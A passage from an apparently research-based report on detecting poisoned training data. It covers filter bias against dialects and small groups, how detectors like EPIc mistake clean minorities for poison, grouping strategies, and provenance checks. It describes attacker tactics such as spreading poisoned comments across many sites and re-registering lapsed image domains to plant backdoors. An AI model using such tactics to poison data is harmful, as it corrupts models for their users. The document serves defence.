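If poison is ten times as common in forum posts as in patents, a forum post needs only about a tenth as much evidence from its score to reach the same odds of being poisoned. Defenders rarely know these rates, but even a rough ranking of sources by how easily outsiders can add text would help.

### Ordinary filters already remove groups unevenly

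In ordinary curation, developers apply word lists and single thresholds to whole corpora. C4's filter dropped every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. An audit by Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of the documents a dialect classifier assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters concerned science, medicine and law.

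In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same word list and three other filters on newer Common Crawl text. Among sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of racial and misogynist slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction. Because these percentages cover only flagged sentences, they don't show what share of all such mentions a filter would remove. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content they reviewed, but that figure is probably not typical of flagged content, since the researchers chose sentences on which the automated systems tended to disagree.

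Learned filters can also score dialects unevenly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text. Thirteen gave African American Language lower average scores than White Mainstream English, which makes those filters more likely to remove it.

The size of that gap is uncertain because the classifier that identified the dialects often made mistakes. Native speakers checked C4 documents that it had labeled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents with a classifier probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The comparison of filters used texts with a probability of at least 80%, so part of the gap may come from filters correctly rejecting junk. Dodge and colleagues used the same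 classifier, so their 42% is also uncertain.

Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited the CLIP similarity filter on 12.8 million image–caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw collection behind the DataComp data sets, in *Who's in and who's out?*. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption vectors are most similar. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and the filter kept 48% of them. These figures imply that it kept about 20% of pairs in all other languages combined and raised the English share to about 57%. OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so a low score can mean that CLIP represents the language poorly, even if the caption fits the picture.

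Hong and colleagues also found lower pass rates for captions that mentioned LGBTQ+ identities and for websites under many non-Western country domains. Stock-photo sites had the highest rates. The researchers caution that the groups' websites may differ in how carefully they describe images, so the filter's treatment of a group may not cause every gap.

Some text filters measure how predictable a passage is to a small language model. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), these filters keep text that resembles what the small model was trained on. A poison detector with a narrow clean reference set works in much the same way, so it probably has the same weakness.

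### Poison detectors and small clean groups

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues measured this for labelled images in *Like Oil and Water* (2025). They used two data sets to test EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes images whose effect on training is unlike that of any others. One data set, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and its smallest group is water birds on land. The other contains photographs of faces, which the model has to sort into blond and not blond, and its smallest group is blond men.

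EPIc removed images in these small groups about as fast as poisoned images, and much faster than images in the common groups. To measure the harm, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove images from small groups.

| Data and attack | Worst group's accuracy, small groups protected | Worst group's accuracy, ordinary EPIc | Overall accuracy, small groups protected | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIc |
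|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Birds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Birds, targeted images | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| Faces, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so anyone who checked only that figure would have missed the harm. Removing the small groups gave almost no extra protection, since the attack success rates were nearly the same in both versions. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and the drop for faces is the only clear one. For birds, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

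GEORGE, a method for improving accuracy on small groups, clusters the representations within each class and gives the smallest clusters more weight in training. On Waterbirds, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the backdoor poison and 93.4% of the water birds on land, but only 12.5% of the common groups. Activation Clustering, a feature-space detector, also looks for a small cluster within a class, so it could easily remove both the poison and the clean minority here. The test was hard because the poison came from common groups and was falsely given the label of the smallest clean group.

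Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, samples with flipped labels will probably have a higher training error than clean samples from a small group. Methods that give high-error samples more weight therefore strengthen the poison most. The result is mildly encouraging for detection, since removing the samples with the highest error would reach the poison first, but the EPIc experiment suggests that the difference in error can be too small to use in practice.

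*RPP* measured how unequal class sizes affect detection. The researchers shrank nine of the ten classes of handwritten digits, then added a trigger to images from the small classes and labelled them as the large one. Activation Clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the large class was twice the size of the others, and 31.5% when it was 100 times their size. At the ratio of 100, another detector, SCALE-UP, found all the poisoned images but also flagged 84.3% of the clean ones. At a ratio of 200, both detectors flagged almost nothing, which looks more like a breakdown of the procedure than a gradual loss of accuracy.

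The paper's own detector tries to avoid the problem by testing each image separately. It adds random noise $\epsilon_j$ to an image $J$ times and averages the largest change in any class probability:

$$\tilde\Delta(x) = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_y\,\big|p_y(x)-p_y(x+\epsilon_j)\big|.$$

A strong trigger keeps the prediction stable, so a low score is suspicious. The threshold comes from a clean calibration set with the same mix of sources as the data, which limits the average false-positive rate but not the rate for each source. If the detector flags 0.5% of the clean examples from a source that makes up 99% of the data and 50% of those from a source that makes up the other 1%, the average false-positive rate is about 1%. The score also requires class probabilities, which web text doesn't have.

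*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), a paper on another detector, lists as a limitation that its method may flag small classes more often, but does not measure this. No one seems to have published such a measurement for a poison detector on a web corpus. It would have to look at small groups directly. Deas and colleagues found only 15,907 documents classified as African American Language among the 1.8 billion in FineWeb-Edu. A detector that removed 1% of that corpus would discard 18 million documents, so it could remove all 15,907 without visibly changing the average.

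### Dividing the corpus into groups

Before scoring pages within sources, a defender has to decide what counts as a source. The website's domain is the simplest choice, but one domain can host very different material. Google's patent archive, for example, contains original English, machine translation and badly scanned text, so a typical page of one kind can look strange among the others.

Topic classifiers offer another way to divide the corpus. The Dolma 3 pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested already uses one, WebOrganizer, to choose its quality thresholds. Pages can also be grouped by language, though automatic identification is unreliable for small languages. Grouping them by crawl date makes a sudden change on a site easier to notice.

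Combining these divisions soon produces very small groups. With 100 languages, 94 topics and 12 crawl months, there are 112,800 combinations. A corpus of 260 million documents would average about 2,300 per group, but some groups would have millions and many would have none.

A very small group can make detection impossible. In a group of $n$ pages, no page can lie more than

$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt n}$$

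sample standard deviations from the group's average, because an extreme page also inflates the standard deviation. For ten pages the limit is 2.85, so a threshold of three standard deviations can never flag anything, however strange the page. One remedy is to estimate the group's average partly from a larger parent group, such as all pages in the same language:

$$\hat\mu_g = \frac{n_g\,\bar s_g + m\,\mu_{\text{parent}}}{n_g+m}.$$

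Here $\bar s_g$ is the average score of the group's own $n_g$ pages, and $m$ determines how much weight the parent gets. With $m=100$, a site with ten pages gets 9% of its estimate from its own data, while a site with 10,000 pages gets 99%.

Another option is to group items by their vectors, which requires no records of where they came from. Gupta and Passerone describe an image pipeline of this kind for DINOv2, a vision model. It compares 1.2 billion web images with a curated collection, uses clustering to balance the subjects, and selects 142 million of the images. Such groups are less suitable for finding poison, because poisoned items that differ enough from clean ones to be detectable may form their own cluster, where each would look normal.

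Scoring within a domain has the same weakness when an attacker controls the whole site. If all 300 pages of a new website are poisoned, they define what is normal there. The defender can compare the site's average with those of other sites, but harmless small sources will stand out again. In the example above, the Welsh pages would be the most suspicious group in the corpus. To tell a small community from an attacker, the defender needs other information, such as how long the site has existed.

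An attacker can also spread poison over many sites. If 250 sites each contain one poisoned page, no site's average changes noticeably, and a detector has to find each page individually. In the earlier example of dilution, a comment shifted a long document's score by a quarter of a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 1% of the clean pages on every site would catch 1.9% of the pages with such a comment, or about five of the 250. Detecting the other 245 requires a comparison across sites.

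### What provenance records can catch

Some poisoning leaves evidence in an item's history even if its vector looks normal. The clearest case is an image that someone replaced after the curator listed its address. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so any change to the file produces a different code. If the curator publishes a hash of each original image, anyone who downloads the images later can detect every replacement, including one whose vector is almost the same as the original's.

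However, a defender who rejected every mismatch would lose a large part of the data, because many images change for harmless reasons, as the repeat downloads of LAION-400M showed. A perceptual hash would keep many of these images because it changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. But it might also accept a picture with a small trigger in one corner. A reasonable compromise is to accept exact matches and screen the others more carefully. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the curator listed it.

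Domain records can also help detect this attack. If a domain's current registration began after the curator listed its images, the domain probably lapsed and someone registered it again. Images on lapsed domains were a small share of every data set that Carlini and colleagues checked, so dropping them removes little data. This test misses hacked websites and may miss domains that were sold without lapsing.

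For text, the most useful record may be where and when the same passage appeared. Ordinary deduplication compares whole pages, often by the share of short word sequences that they have in common:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Suppose two pages of 1,000 words each share a 40-word comment and nothing else. Each page has 996 sequences of five words, and 36 of these come entirely from the comment, so the pages' Jaccard similarity is $J = 36/1{,}956$, or 1.8%. No deduplication program would treat the pages as copies. This may be why deduplication made no difference when Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved pages.

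A search for repeated passages would easily find the comment. If the same 40 words first appear on 250 unrelated domains in a single month, the defender has good reason to review them. But press releases, cookie notices and popular quotations spread the same way, so a burst alone does not justify removing the passage. Automatic removal could again affect some groups more than others. Deas and colleagues found that nearly 15% of the documents classified as African American Language in C4, before the word list was applied, shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Exact matching also misses passages that make the same claim in different words.

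This check conflicts with a proposal for safer data collection that *Pick your Poison* (2023) attributes to Carlini and colleagues, which is to keep only content that appears on many different websites. The proposal treats repetition as a sign that content is trustworthy, which is sensible when an attacker controls only a few sites. But if an attacker automatically posts comments across many sites, it would favour the poison over an original article that appears only once. A developer who wants to use repetition as evidence therefore also has to check whether the copies are independent, for example whether they accumulated over years or all appeared in the same week.

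Developers already drop some sources by name. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes using a list of about 3.7 million records, originally compiled for school internet filters, to identify adult websites in the OSCAR corpus. People and programs update the list two or three times a week. A similar list of known poisoning sites would be easy to apply, but it couldn't include a site that nobody has reported yet.

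All these checks can miss a poisoned comment under an article in a reputable newspaper. The domain is old and hasn't changed owners, the comment was there when the crawler first saved the page, and its wording may appear nowhere else. To treat the comment differently from the article, the defender needs to know which part of the page it came from. Graf and colleagues found comment sections by searching the saved pages for signs of known comment platforms. A developer could do the same before extracting the text, label each passage, and then score comments as a separate source or leave them out. After extraction, the markup is gone and comments are much harder to tell from the article.

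### How complete the records are

The audits of C4 and CommonPool also give an idea of how often basic records exist.

| Record | Items checked | Share with a record |
|---|---|---|
| First date in the Internet Archive | Web pages in C4 | about 65% |
| First date in the Internet Archive | 1 million image addresses in CommonPool | 22.7% |
| Country of the server | about 200,000 websites in CommonPool | 95.7% |
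| Subject category of the website | 100,000 websites in CommonPool | 94.4% |

Dates are the most useful of these records for detecting poison, but they also have the largest gaps. A defender who rejected every image address that the Internet Archive had never saved would lose more than three quarters of the images. Existing records can also mislead, because the archive may first save a page months after publication, and the server's country is often just the location of a data centre. Dates for whole domains are probably more complete than dates for single image addresses, but they can't show when one page changed.

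Search tools let a defender who has found one odd passage look for others like it. Dodge and colleagues published a searchable index of C4, and newer tools such as WIMBD and infini-gram let users count and find phrases in several open corpora. But the defender needs a phrase to search for and access to the corpus, and Deas and colleagues point out that the training data for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 is not available for outside analysis.

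Public documentation mostly describes training data at a higher level than individual pages. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces the licences and origins of published training sets. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Outsiders can use both to learn which sources a developer relied on, but finding 250 altered pages requires page records that include addresses, capture dates and hashes. For a closed model, only the developer can keep and check those records.
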